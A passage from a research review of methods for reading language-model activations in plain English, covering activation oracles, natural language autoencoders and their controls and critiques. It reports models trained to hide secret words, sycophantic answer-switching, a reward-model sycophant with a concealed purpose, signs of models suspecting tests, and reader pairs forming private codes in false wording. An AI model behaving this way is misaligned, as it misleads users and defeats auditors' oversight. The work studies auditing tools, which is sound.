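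A model given the text could therefore pass the test, but a reader receives activations, so Li and colleagues also checked whether the text can be recovered from them. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from the activations of one layer. An ordinary copy of Llama then answered the questions from the rebuilt text and averaged 64%, compared with 61% for the LatentQA reader on the same layer. The reader scored higher on athletes' positions (68% against 58%) but much lower on foods' countries of origin (30% against 59%). So rebuilding the text is enough to reach this score, but the reader may not work by literally rebuilding the input.

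*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses text inversion openly. One model rebuilds the text from a single activation vector without seeing any question, and a separate model answers questions from the rebuilt text alone. When an answer is wrong, a user can check whether the rebuilt text lacked the needed detail or the second model misused it. On texts of up to 64 tokens, the method scored 0.61 out of 1 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.49 for the best reader that answers questions directly and 0.42 for an activation oracle. Part of this lead may be specific to the grader, because Qwen3-32B supplied both the training rewards and the test scores. Training also rewards only the recovery of what the text says, so the method is not designed to find hidden knowledge in a target model.

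### Invented people

To test for knowledge that the text can't supply, Li and colleagues invented people and fine-tuned target models on their biographies. They made three versions of the test, and comparing them shows where the answers come from. In the original version, a person's country, food and other attributes fit the name. The shuffled version reassigns the attributes at random. Karvonen and colleagues later rebuilt this version for their oracles. In the fantasy version, both the names and the attributes are made up. The table gives average accuracy over six attributes for Llama.

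| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.2% | 22.7% | 32.7% |
| Shuffled | 1.2% | 11.8% | 3.5% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the original version, a model that had never encountered these people was right 15% of the time from their names alone. The LatentQA reader was right twice as often, but lost almost all of its accuracy once names no longer predicted attributes. Patchscopes kept more of its accuracy, mainly on sports and board games. It gets one attempt per layer of the model and counts as right if any attempt contains the answer, and there are few common sports to choose from.

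When Li and colleagues gave a reader activations from the shuffled target, its answers matched the original attributes better than the ones the target had learned. They conclude that the reader was using its own associations. That is plausible but not certain, because the target started from the same language model and probably kept the same associations with names. The scores of zero on the fantasy version are also hard to interpret, because a reader would have to produce made-up words it had never seen.

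A further experiment, which reversed the roles, is more convincing. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the reader on a new set of fantasy people and gave it activations from an ordinary Llama that hadn't been trained on them. A reader that only translated the target's activations should have scored 0%. It averaged 27%, about the same as the 24% it scored when the target had also been trained on the facts. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of the correct answers were guesses from a short list, but the reader's answers clearly included information that couldn't have come from the target.

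Li and colleagues tested 8-billion-parameter readers trained only on LatentQA data. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles, which had broader training, did clearly better than untrained models on the shuffled version. The oracles' training data contained none of these facts, so this gain must have come from the activations.

### One neutral reply, five secret words

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* comes closest to the ideal control, because it changes the target's weights and keeps the text the same. The researchers fine-tuned five copies of Qwen3-8B, each to give hints about a different secret word: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They then sent each copy the message "Give me a hint about your secret word" and, instead of letting it reply, inserted a neutral reply such as "Okay, got it." The oracle received activations from this reply only. If it relied on the text alone, it would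 have to name the same word for all five copies.

With the fixed reply, an oracle trained in the usual way, on activations from the original Qwen3-8B, named the right word in 68% of cases. It reached 94% when the copies wrote their own hints, but it could then also have reconstructed the hint and guessed the word from it, as a person would. The fixed reply rules this out, and most of the accuracy remains.

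The result has limits. For copies trained to refuse when asked for the secret, the oracle was 44% accurate with their own replies to hint requests but only 2% accurate with the neutral reply. On unrelated questions, such as sums, it never found the secret word for either kind of copy. A simple classifier could tell almost perfectly which copy any of these activations came from, but it was trained on the same copies, so it may have identified the copy without detecting the word.

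The control also revealed a weakness in oracles trained on fine-tuned copies, though one might expect these oracles to be specialists. The figures below are all for targets that give hints.

| Source of the oracle's training activations | Target's own hint | Neutral reply |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 68% |
| A copy with a different secret word | 71% | 4% |
| A copy with the same secret word | 35% | 0.4% |

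A likely reason is that the "leaf" oracle's training activations, for example, all contained traces of "leaf", but hardly any correct answers mentioned leaves, so the oracle learned to ignore those traces. Some of the information still reached it. When the researchers removed the oracle's adapter from layers 18 to 23, the probability it gave to the correct word rose by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Shenoy and colleagues found something similar for introspection adapters, which were worse at reporting a behaviour that every training copy shared. If the targets' own hints had been the only test, the oracles trained on a different word would have looked moderately good, at 71%.

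### The critique of released oracles

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues had released on questions closer to safety work than the secret-word laboratory task. Most of the questions were about the reasoning of Qwen3-32B. A later workshop version is titled *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*.

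Their most basic complaint is that the oracle's answers are vague. They asked it 77 questions about 33 chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) in subjects such as geometry, physics and logic. Another language model judged 49.4% of the answers vague or generic. Such answers are often roughly right but too general to be proved wrong, so they add little insight into the problem. More specific answers were often false. For example, when the problem was about arranging plates in a circle, the oracle described arrangements of the letters in BANANA.

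Jakkli and colleagues designed three tests so that text inversion would not help. In one, the target received either a complete problem, such as a swimming pool with its length and width, or an incomplete version that gave only the area. They found 54 neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that could occur in the reasoning about either version, and asked the oracle about the activations from those phrases. The oracle gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. It reported missing information in 59% of the complete problems and never correctly identified what was missing from the incomplete ones.

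This is strong evidence that the verdict did not track the missing information, but weaker evidence that the oracle failed to extract something present in the activations. In problems of this type, the target model often fails to detect the gap, and its activations may then contain little for any reader to find.

The second test was about sycophancy, which here means changing an answer to suit the user. The team collected moral dilemmas on which Qwen3-32B switched from answer A to answer B when the user hinted at a preference, although its reasoning never mentioned the user. Given the activations from the whole response, the oracle distinguished sycophantic from ordinary responses with an AUROC of 0.60. Its AUROC for predicting whether the target would answer A or B was 0.55. A probe trained on the same activations reached 0.77, but Jakkli and colleagues scored it on its own training data,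 which inflates its score. With only ten responses of each kind, an AUROC of 0.60 has a margin of error of roughly 0.25 in either direction, so the test can't distinguish a useless oracle from a fairly good one.

In the third test, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the target wrote it. The oracle kept producing "10" and "12", even when the right answer was 138 or −8,369. The team did not check whether the oracle ranked the right number just below these.

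Oracles did a little better at explaining why a model backtracks (stops and revises its reasoning). Jakkli and colleagues asked the oracle three questions at each of about 2,300 points where Qwen3-32B backtracked or changed its approach and the preceding text did not make the reason obvious. About 10% of the oracle's answers were correct and specific. After they removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text, about 5% remained.

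To test where the correct explanations came from, the team changed the earlier reasoning but kept the words at the recorded position the same. In one case, a model checked 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and the edited version checked the last digit instead. The oracle's explanation changed to match, but the phrase "units digit" appeared just before the recorded words. Across 15 such edits, whenever the explanation changed correctly, it repeated a keyword from just before the recorded words. The answer did depend on the activations, but perhaps only on what they preserved of the last sentence, which is a weakness of controls that change the earlier text.

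A case study on censorship shows that an oracle can answer from its own knowledge rather than from activations. Qwen3 models tend to evade questions on topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests, and an oracle given their activations supplied the withheld facts. But it supplied them at least as readily without activations. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3, so it learned the same facts in pretraining, and its oracle training seems to have weakened the censorship.

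Jakkli and colleagues also report successes. When choosing among four explanations for a change in reasoning, the oracle was right on 66% of 15 questions, while a language model given only the recorded words was right on 47%, a difference of three questions. The oracle scored 45% at predicting the words just before the recorded ones, compared with 19.5% for the language model, but this was one of the oracle's training tasks.

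Steering gave the clearest success. The team added a vector for "pirate" to the target's activations, too weak to change the text noticeably. A language model that read the output found nothing unusual, but the oracle detected the shift, so it must have used the activations. The test covered only one concept, however, and the LatentQA training data includes a pirate persona.

### The reply: hidden signal and too few activations

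*Building Better Activation Oracles* (June 2026) is partly a reply to the critique by Jakkli and colleagues. It accepts that oracles hallucinate and are often vague, but argues that some of the poor scores came from the critique's method of measurement. Karvonen co-wrote the reply, and Nanda supervised both it and the critique.

One argument is that Qwen-based oracles tend to answer "No" whatever the question. If an oracle gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3 for every sycophantic response and 0.1 for every ordinary one, it will answer "No" each time and be right half the time, even though its probabilities separate the two groups perfectly and the AUROC is 1.0. On a sycophancy task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.83.

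This is a good reason to prefer AUROC, but it doesn't explain the critique's sycophancy result, which was already an AUROC. A habit of answering "No" can't lower that score. The gap between 0.60 and 0.83 must have other causes, such as different examples, questions or models, or chance, since the earlier test used only twenty responses. The higher score also comes from activations over a chain of thought. Without a text-only baseline for the same examples, it doesn't show that the oracle did more than recover the reasoning.

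The argument has some force against the matched phrases, where Jakkli and colleagues compared verdicts, not probabilities. The oracle was not stuck on "No" there, since it reported missing information more than half the time, but a small shift in its probabilities could still have gone unnoticed.

The other argument is that the oracle received too few activations. On a backtracking task with Qwen3-8B, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given only the last activation and 2.10 when given the last 50. It matched a copy of Qwen3-8B that was given the full text when it received about 20 activations, and scored higher than the copy when it received 50. Jakkli and colleagues supplied only a few activations in their backtracking test, so they probably underestimated the oracle, but in the sycophancy test they supplied activations from the whole response. More activations also give the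 oracle more text to reconstruct.

Early in the project, the researchers trained a stricter baseline on the same tasks as the oracle but gave it the text up to that point instead of activations. It performed similarly to the oracle. They mention this only in a footnote and don't regard it as strong evidence, because they ran the experiment once and are unsure of the result. If it holds up, training a model on the text would work about as well as an oracle for monitoring a model's reasoning, though oracles could still be useful for finding out what each activation contains or for auditing a model with different weights.

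### A better recipe, and what each part adds

The team also built AObench, a set of eleven tasks meant to be hard to solve by text inversion. They include the secret word, sycophancy, missing information and backtracking. One task repeats the control with identical words from different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ in a meaningful way. Scores are adjusted so that guessing gets 0. The original recipe scored 0.244 and the new one 0.435, with four changes:

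- New questions replace the LatentQA data. A language model splits a chain of thought in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations.
- For the tasks that predict nearby text, the target's own reasoning replaces web pages.
- The oracle receives activations from five neighbouring layers, 21 to 25 of Qwen3-8B's 36, instead of one.
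- The inserted vectors are twice as strong.

| Change to the original recipe | Gain when tested alone |
|---|---|
| New questions | 0.066 |
| The target's own text | 0.030 |
| Five layers | About 0.05 |
| One better-placed layer, at 62% depth | 0.025 |
| All four changes together | 0.191 |

The new questions contributed the most, about a third of the total gain. One well-chosen layer gives half the benefit of five, and training with it takes less compute. The separate gains of the first three changes add up to about 0.15. The rest of the total gain comes from stronger vectors, which had a small effect on the overall score, and from interactions between the changes.

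The workshop abstract of *Building Better Activation Oracles* calls the gains modest but significant. A combined score for avoiding false claims rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. That score fell at first when the new questions were added, probably because specific answers can be wrong in more ways than vague ones. Specificity rose from 0.076 to 0.205 on a scale adjusted for guessing, which is still low. The team also reports a significant improvement on the test with identical words, so the gain is not just better text inversion. But it warns that language models are unreliable judges of open-ended answers.

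The researchers also trained an oracle directly on the kind of task an auditor cares about, using a set of difficult questions about chains of thought. The oracle regularly matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. A probe takes far less compute to train and has no general knowledge to fill gaps with, so it is the better tool for a fixed yes-or-no question with labelled examples. The case for an oracle depends on open-ended questions, or on questions for which nobody has labels.

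They also tried reinforcement learning with a reward that included a swap test, which checks whether the answer changes when the activations come from a different context. Some scores rose and others fell. The main obstacle was again that language models could not reliably distinguish good answers from bad ones.

### Knowing when to trust an answer

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to measure confidence on the secret-word task, using 20 words, four oracles and 6,000 samples for each. The task has a built-in control, because without activations an oracle would get identical input for all 20 words and could be right at most one time in 20. With activations, all four oracles did much better than that.

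In the table, AUROC measures how well the oracle's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the share of right answers. For example, an oracle that is always 90% confident but right half the time has an error of 0.40.

| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 | 0.56–0.78 |
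| Probability of the answer's tokens | 22–43% | 0.67–0.91 | 0.04–0.26 |
| Probability of "very high" among five fixed labels | 22–43% | 0.64–0.81 | 0.07–0.43 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 | 0.06–0.18 |
| Relative probability of each of the 20 possible words | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 | 0.08–0.13 |

The confidence number that the oracle writes is useless, since one oracle wrote "100" practically every time and another was more confident on average when it was wrong. Comparing the 20 possible words works best. It also raises accuracy, because in free text the oracle often answers with a generic word such as "secret" or "password". When Torrielli and colleagues restricted the oracle to the list, it found the right word in a third to a half of the cases where it had failed in free text. So the oracle often has more information than its written answer shows. But an auditor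 looking for an unknown secret rarely has a list that is sure to contain it.

Checking whether samples agree doesn't require a list. *Building Better Activation Oracles* tests this on the secret-word task by keeping an answer only if at least 8 of 10 samples agree. Without this filter, 46.6% of answers were right. The filter kept 19.4% of the items, and 94.3% of those were right, but it discarded more than half of the right answers. That is probably a good trade-off for an auditor who has to follow up every lead.

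High agreement doesn't prove that an answer came from the activations. The oracle that answered "10" and "12" to one arithmetic problem after another was also consistent. The oracles with a blind spot for their own word were often confident in a wrong one, and in one example the oracle gave its top answer a probability of 0.85 and the right word almost zero. The filter works on secret words because a fixed guess can't be right for 20 different targets. On a new task, an auditor would first have to check that the answers change when the activations do.

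### Which earlier results hold up

Judged by these controls, some of Karvonen and colleagues' results are more informative than others. For each result, the table shows whether an oracle could have achieved it by rebuilding the text, and how well the oracle could have done with no activations.

| Result | Possible from rebuilt text? | Expected without activations |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions about a text | Yes | Half right |
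| Secret word, 21% | No | At most 5% with 20 words |
| User's gender, 97% | No | Half right |
| Encoded instruction, 59% | Perhaps, since the prompt contains it in Base64 | Close to 0% |
| Invented people, 14% to 35% | No | About 5% |
| Subject of fine-tuning, about 2 out of 5 | No, since both models processed the same prompt | The same answer for every model |

The secret word result has the best support. Torrielli and colleagues found the effect in four oracles from two model families, and it survived when every target gave the same neutral reply. The results on gender, invented people and the subject of fine-tuning also require information from the target's weights. In all these cases, researchers had trained the information into the target.

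The yes-or-no questions show that activations preserve much of the text and that an oracle can answer new questions about it, but not that it can go beyond the text. The same is true of the factual questions used to test LatentQA and Patchscopes. The least certain use is explaining why a model reasons as it does, which is also the use closest to everyday monitoring. With a handful of activations, the original oracles gave explanations that were specific, correct and ahead of the text in about 5% of cases. Nobody has yet published a test of the improved oracles against a model trained on the same text.

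## Readers trained by reconstruction, without questions

Activation oracles learn from questions whose answers researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, consider this their central limitation. Known answers exist for only a narrow range of activations, so an oracle must generalize to the rest. Training without labels could use any text, so far fewer activations would be unlike the training data. The context-prediction task used to train activation oracles also needs no labels, but it rewards text inversion, which means recovering the text from its activations.

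### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models that both start as copies of the target. The verbalizer receives one activation h, inserted into a fixed prompt in place of a word, and writes a description z of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor receives only this description and outputs a vector ĥ(z). Training minimises the average of

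‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

over activations from ordinary text and descriptions sampled from the verbalizer. Both vectors have length 1, so the error equals 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. It is 0 for a perfect match and 2 for perpendicular vectors.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. Gradients can't pass through the words the verbalizer produces, so it learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with the smallest reconstruction errors more probable. The team measures progress by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is R-squared applied to activations. If the reconstruction error is 0.15, and always guessing the average activation gives an error of 0.60, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.60 = 0.75.

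The objective does not require readable English, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models, with supervision, on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about what a language model would attend to at the end of a text. A penalty later keeps the verbalizer close to the style of those summaries. The first stage gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. The method still uses some supervision, and the team acknowledges that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

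### Predicting text through a short list of concepts

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, use a different training signal that needs no labels, the text that comes next. Their encoder compares each activation of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 32,768 learned directions, called concepts, and keeps the 16 strongest. A decoder, a copy of the target with a LoRA adapter, must predict the next 16 tokens of a web page from these concepts alone. The encoder never receives a question, so its concepts have to be useful for many purposes. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the decoder on labelled questions about users, such as whether the target assumes a user is married.

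Once pretraining reached 36 million tokens, the decoder did about as well as a LatentQA reader with access to the full activations on two user attributes absent from training, gender and age. Another test used jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving harmful information. When the harmful request was framed as a dream, the decoder identified it in 50% of cases, and every other method did so in less than 30%. But the request was in the prompt, so text inversion could explain this success.

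In a cleaner test, Huang and colleagues added a vector for a concept to the target's activations on the message "Hi.", which contains no clue to the concept. The decoder named the concept much more often than the LatentQA reader or the target itself, although it had never been trained on altered activations. They also found that more pretraining data improved results on these tasks. However, the quality of the learned concepts levelled off at around 100 million tokens, which is very little text for a language model, so the supply of training text did not limit the decoder with this objective.

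### Answers to questions nobody asked

An autoencoder can reveal something that no researcher thought to ask about. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another language to a prompt written in English. In one such case, descriptions of the activations mentioned Russian well before the reply began, even before the word "vodka" in the prompt. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to look for and find faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. An activation oracle might have given the same answer if asked whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker, but the researchers had no reason to ask.

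Their hardest test used a version of the reward-model sycophant, based on Claude Haiku 3.5, that had learned about reward models' biases from invented documents. The introspection adapter of Shenoy and colleagues never revealed such a model's purpose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an autoencoder on generic text that excluded these documents. An auditing agent using it could identify the purpose without access to the sycophant's training data, which the team had not reliably achieved with earlier tools. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same text did not help.

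Two details limit this result. Both halves of the autoencoder started as copies of the sycophant, so their weights already held what it had learned from the documents. The choice of layer also mattered. The successful autoencoder used a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had located a relevant feature. Autoencoders trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor with an unknown model would have no earlier work to guide the choice of layer.

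Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether reconstruction training helps verbalizers learn to answer questions. They fine-tuned verbalizers on Pan and colleagues' question data, turning them into activation oracles. These oracles did better than one trained on the question data alone, but longer reconstruction training did not reliably improve them. Oracles first trained to reproduce the preceding text were often just as good and took less compute to train. The main reason to train on reconstruction is therefore the unprompted descriptions it produces.

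### Some abilities decline with longer training

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026), Bazzani and Mossing tested how these descriptions change during training. They trained autoencoders for Qwen3-8B and built tests that resemble auditing tasks. One test asks for a fact about a text's author or origin, such as the author's native language. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from the autoencoder's descriptions than from the text itself. The clues were in the text, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone. Qwen had therefore picked up clues that it did not use when asked directly.

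The question in another test is whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer, which depends on what the target would have answered without the hint. Bazzani and Mossing averaged results over 12 training runs of 500 steps each. Every test score they tracked improved sharply in the first 100 steps, but the scores then diverged.

| What the description should reveal | After step 100 |
|---|---|
| A secret word, or a concept added to the activations | Improved for most of the remaining training |
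| Whether a hint caused an error, or a blogger's age group | No further gain |
| How the target solved a maths problem, or the period of a book | Declined |

The declines occurred while the reconstruction reward was still rising. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a description has limited space, and training may replace information useful to an auditor with details that are more useful for rebuilding the activation. Where scores stayed flat, the activations may contain little more to report. In either case, a developer can't tell from the training signal when to stop, and needs tests with known answers to choose the best point.

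They also improved the method by giving the verbalizer activations from many layers and a learned summary of earlier positions. For the last 50 training steps, a language model also checks each description against the text, and the reward favours true claims over false ones. This substantially raised the share of true claims. It also made the verbalizer less sensitive to added concepts, but caused no other clear loss. When they applied the same check throughout training, false claims became rarer mainly because the descriptions became vaguer.

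### Fine-tuned targets and activation differences

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tests whether four autoencoders released by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still work after their target models are fine-tuned. FVE changed little or rose on copies of Qwen2.5-7B and two Gemma models fine-tuned with a secret word, but fell by 0.24 to 0.39 on copies of Llama-3.3-70B for prompts about the secret. The Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens. An autoencoder can therefore read a fine-tuned variant nearly as well as the base model or not at all, depending on how much the fine-tuning changed the model.

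The team then subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned copy's and gave the difference to the verbalizer, which had been trained only on single activations. They tested the verbalizer on word analogies to check that it could interpret such combinations. For example, a good description of the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" should mention "queen". At the best position, between 80% and 87% of the descriptions named the right word, and they almost never mentioned the subtracted one.

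On the secret-word models, the unmodified autoencoder's output included the secret word for most copies at some position in the prompt, including positions before the user's message. But the output also included "book", and to a lesser extent "song", for every copy, so the high hit rates for the copies that conceal those two words are mostly due to false positives.

In further training, Blasi Núñez and colleagues kept the reconstruction reward and added a bonus for naming the right word, using analogies and six of the secret words. On seven other secret words, descriptions from the Qwen autoencoder then named the right one 35.8% of the time, up from 9.2%. In most cases, they mentioned any given wrong word less than 2% of the time, so the autoencoder had not merely learned to list likely words. For Gemma-3-12B, the rate rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%. The bonus requires targets with known secrets,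 so this gain depended on labeled data.

They also compared methods on three copies of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on harmful advice. An agent used each method's output to guess what the fine-tuning had changed. It received a grade from 1 to 5, averaged over five runs. The table includes Activation Difference Lens, a method from Minder and colleagues.

| Fine-tuning data | Activation Difference Lens | Activation oracle | Autoencoder | Talking to the models only |
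|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The autoencoder did better than conversation alone but worse, on average, than both other methods. The oracle's lead over it comes mostly from the financial model, and three models are too few to rank the two readers with confidence. The autoencoder got lower grades because its descriptions usually open with a genre, such as a blog-style article, which probably helps to rebuild an activation but tells an auditor little. The descriptions mention the subject of the fine-tuning only in passing, so the agent took the genre for the main finding.

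### Identifying an activation without describing it truly

Anthropic's announcement *Natural language autoencoders* counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction of the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that this test shows only that the text contains enough information to recreate it. Similarly, a passport number identifies its holder without describing them.

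*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, October 2026) tested this objection on a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, using 40 conversations. Another language model rewrote the descriptions to make one claim false. In one case, it changed the user's question about trademark compliance to one about copyright compliance and left every other word the same. Denamganaï passed each description through the reconstructor and checked which of the 40 activations was closest to the result. This was the right activation 95.0% of the time for the original descriptions and 94.9% of the time for the altered ones.

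Training strongly discourages describing the wrong conversation but hardly discourages a wrong detail, because the reward depends so little on any one claim. The reconstructor typically misses the true activation by about 22 degrees, a squared error of 0.1456. One false claim adds 0.06 degrees on average and raises the error to 0.1464, while a description of another conversation adds about 24 degrees and raises it to 0.61.

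Denamganaï also found that the original description scored better than the altered one in 60.2% of comparisons (95% interval 47% to 73%; chance is 50%). This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because it assumes that the original claim was true. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the source text contradicted or failed to support 92.6% of the claims from a released autoencoder for the same model. If the original detail was wrong, both versions are false, and even a perfect judge of truth would have to guess. The retrieval result does not depend on this assumption.

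*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports similar results from a larger audit, also for Qwen2.5-7B. It altered 1,517 specific claims one at a time, and the reconstruction detectably depended on only about 2% of them. The true share is probably higher, because a control recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing a description did little harm, but hiding its content words ruined the reconstruction. The score therefore seems to depend mostly on the description's general subject.

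A verbalizer and its reconstructor could also develop a private code, in which false wording carries real information between them. Dingeto found such codes in all five standard runs on small synthetic models whose true content was known. When an independently trained reconstructor replaced the original one, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. The released autoencoders show little sign of such a code. In Denamganaï's experiment, having an outside model reword a description typically moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as replacing it with another conversation's description.

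Findings differ on whether false claims become more common during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate was substantial but roughly constant. In three open models that Lek and colleagues trained, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026), cited by Lek and colleagues, found that autoencoders with different starting points reached similar reconstruction accuracy but differed in how plausible their descriptions were. A good reconstruction score therefore doesn't show which of several descriptions to believe.

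Users can reduce the problem somewhat by giving more weight to claims about a text's theme than to specific details, and to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such claims were more often true, but they could check this only for claims about the text. Claims about the target's unspoken thoughts, which matter more to an auditor, can't be checked against the text.

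The team used indirect evidence for one such claim, that Claude Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested. Descriptions indicated suspicion in 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both of which were about designing tests. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations and tended to fall when the team made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation representing artificial-looking prompts would produce the same pattern without any belief about being tested. Their explanation fits the data equally well. The measure can still show which of two evaluations seems more artificial to the model, but it can't show whether the model believes it is being tested.

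### Rewarding more than a single best guess

In September 2026, Lek and colleagues proposed a different reward because the original one can fail to reward a true and informative description. Suppose that an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and that a description truthfully narrows this to "horizontal". The reconstructor has to output one vector. If it outputs the vector pointing right, its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. Without the description, the possible errors are 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. The description halved the possibilities but received no reward, because the average of the remaining directions did not change.

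The Flow-NLA method adds random noise to the true activation, and the reconstructor uses the description to help remove it. For example, if the noisy vector lies between right and up, the description "horizontal" rules out up and makes the reconstruction more accurate. The reward combines the errors over many noise levels, so it depends on the whole distribution of activations that fit the description.

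The table compares the two rewards. Accuracy is the share of questions about the source text that a language model answered correctly from the description alone.

| Target | Accuracy, original reward | Accuracy, Flow-NLA | Unsupported or contradicted claims, original reward | Unsupported or contradicted claims, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.7% | 80.3% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.2% | 83.8% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
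| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 77.5% | 78.4% | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported claims by 9 to 17 percentage points without making the descriptions less informative on this test, but most claims still lacked support. The new reward, like the old one, is higher for text that helps predict the activation, whether or not the text is true. The measure would probably count a correct report of an unspoken thought as unsupported.

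### Making the target easier to read

Dingeto's proposal, from July 2026, is to train the target instead of the reader. The method, RECAP, adds small linear predictors that have to recover chosen content from the target's activations. Training minimises

language-modelling loss + w · prediction loss,

where w sets the relative importance of the two. Because the second term also changes the target's own weights, the target learns to keep the chosen content in a form that a simple probe can detect.

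On the small synthetic models, newly trained autoencoders then stated the chosen content correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, the chosen content was the presence of 64 particular words. RECAP raised the AUROC of independent probes for these words from 0.77–0.80 to 0.97–0.99, with little or no loss in language modelling. But a new verbalizer stated the content correctly only 44% to 46% of the time, up from nearly zero without RECAP, and misreported or omitted the rest.

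The probe is therefore more useful as a check on the verbalizer. It distinguished true from false claims with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 on the ordinary model. When an adversary edited descriptions to contain lies while keeping the reconstruction score high, the probe still reached 0.95, but the ordinary model's probe fell to 0.51. This protection covers only content the developer chose before training.

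Training by reconstruction, which needs no known answers, thus lets a reader raise possibilities that no one has asked about, which is useful at the start of an audit. It does not teach the reader to distinguish true details from plausible but false ones. Apart from Flow-NLA, the changes that made reports more accurate relied on known answers: a judge with access to the text, targets with known secrets, or content chosen in advance. Auditors have such answers for the text and for planted secrets, but not for what they have yet to discover.

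## Tests across model families

Most of the activation readers described so far began as copies of their targets, so each new model family requires a new reader. If a reader trained on one family could read another, auditors could skip that training and use a small model to read a much larger one.

### Why activations do not carry over

The most obvious obstacle to using a reader on a different model is that the vectors may differ in length. Llama-3.1-8B keeps 4,096 numbers for each token and Qwen3-4B keeps 2,560, so a reader built for one can't directly accept vectors from the other. Separately trained models also use different directions for the same concept, which would be a problem even if the lengths matched. For example, if model A represents positive sentiment as (1, 0) and French text as (0, 1), while model B represents them as (0, 1) and (−1, 0), a reader trained on A would misread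 B's vector for positive sentiment as French text.

A learned translation layer can fix both problems. The simplest kind is a matrix Π that turns B's vectors into A's. In the example, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0) does this exactly. To find Π for real models, researchers can run both on the same texts and minimise

‖h_A − Π h_B‖²,

where h_A and h_B are the two models' activations at the same point in a text. They can also train Π together with the reader, using only the reader's answers. A matrix from Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen3-4B has about 10.5 million entries.

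Real models differ by more than a rotation like this one. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of models on 5,000 questions. For each question and its answer, it listed the ten other question-answer pairs with the most similar activations in each model. The two models' lists shared only 3% to 11% of their entries, compared with 0.2% by chance. If the models had differed only by a rotation, the lists would have been identical. Some of the disagreement may arise because each model wrote its own answers, but a single matrix can probably translate only roughly between two models' activations.

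### One decoder, many translators

*Universal Activation Verbalizer*, from May 2026, describes a system (UAV) in which one language model, the decoder, reads activations from target models in several families. Each layer of each target needs its own adapter, called a translator here to distinguish it from a LoRA adapter. The translator first turns one activation vector into eight intermediate vectors. Two layers of attention with 64 learned queries then combine information from these into 64 vectors of the same length as the decoder's word embeddings. The default translator has 241 million parameters.

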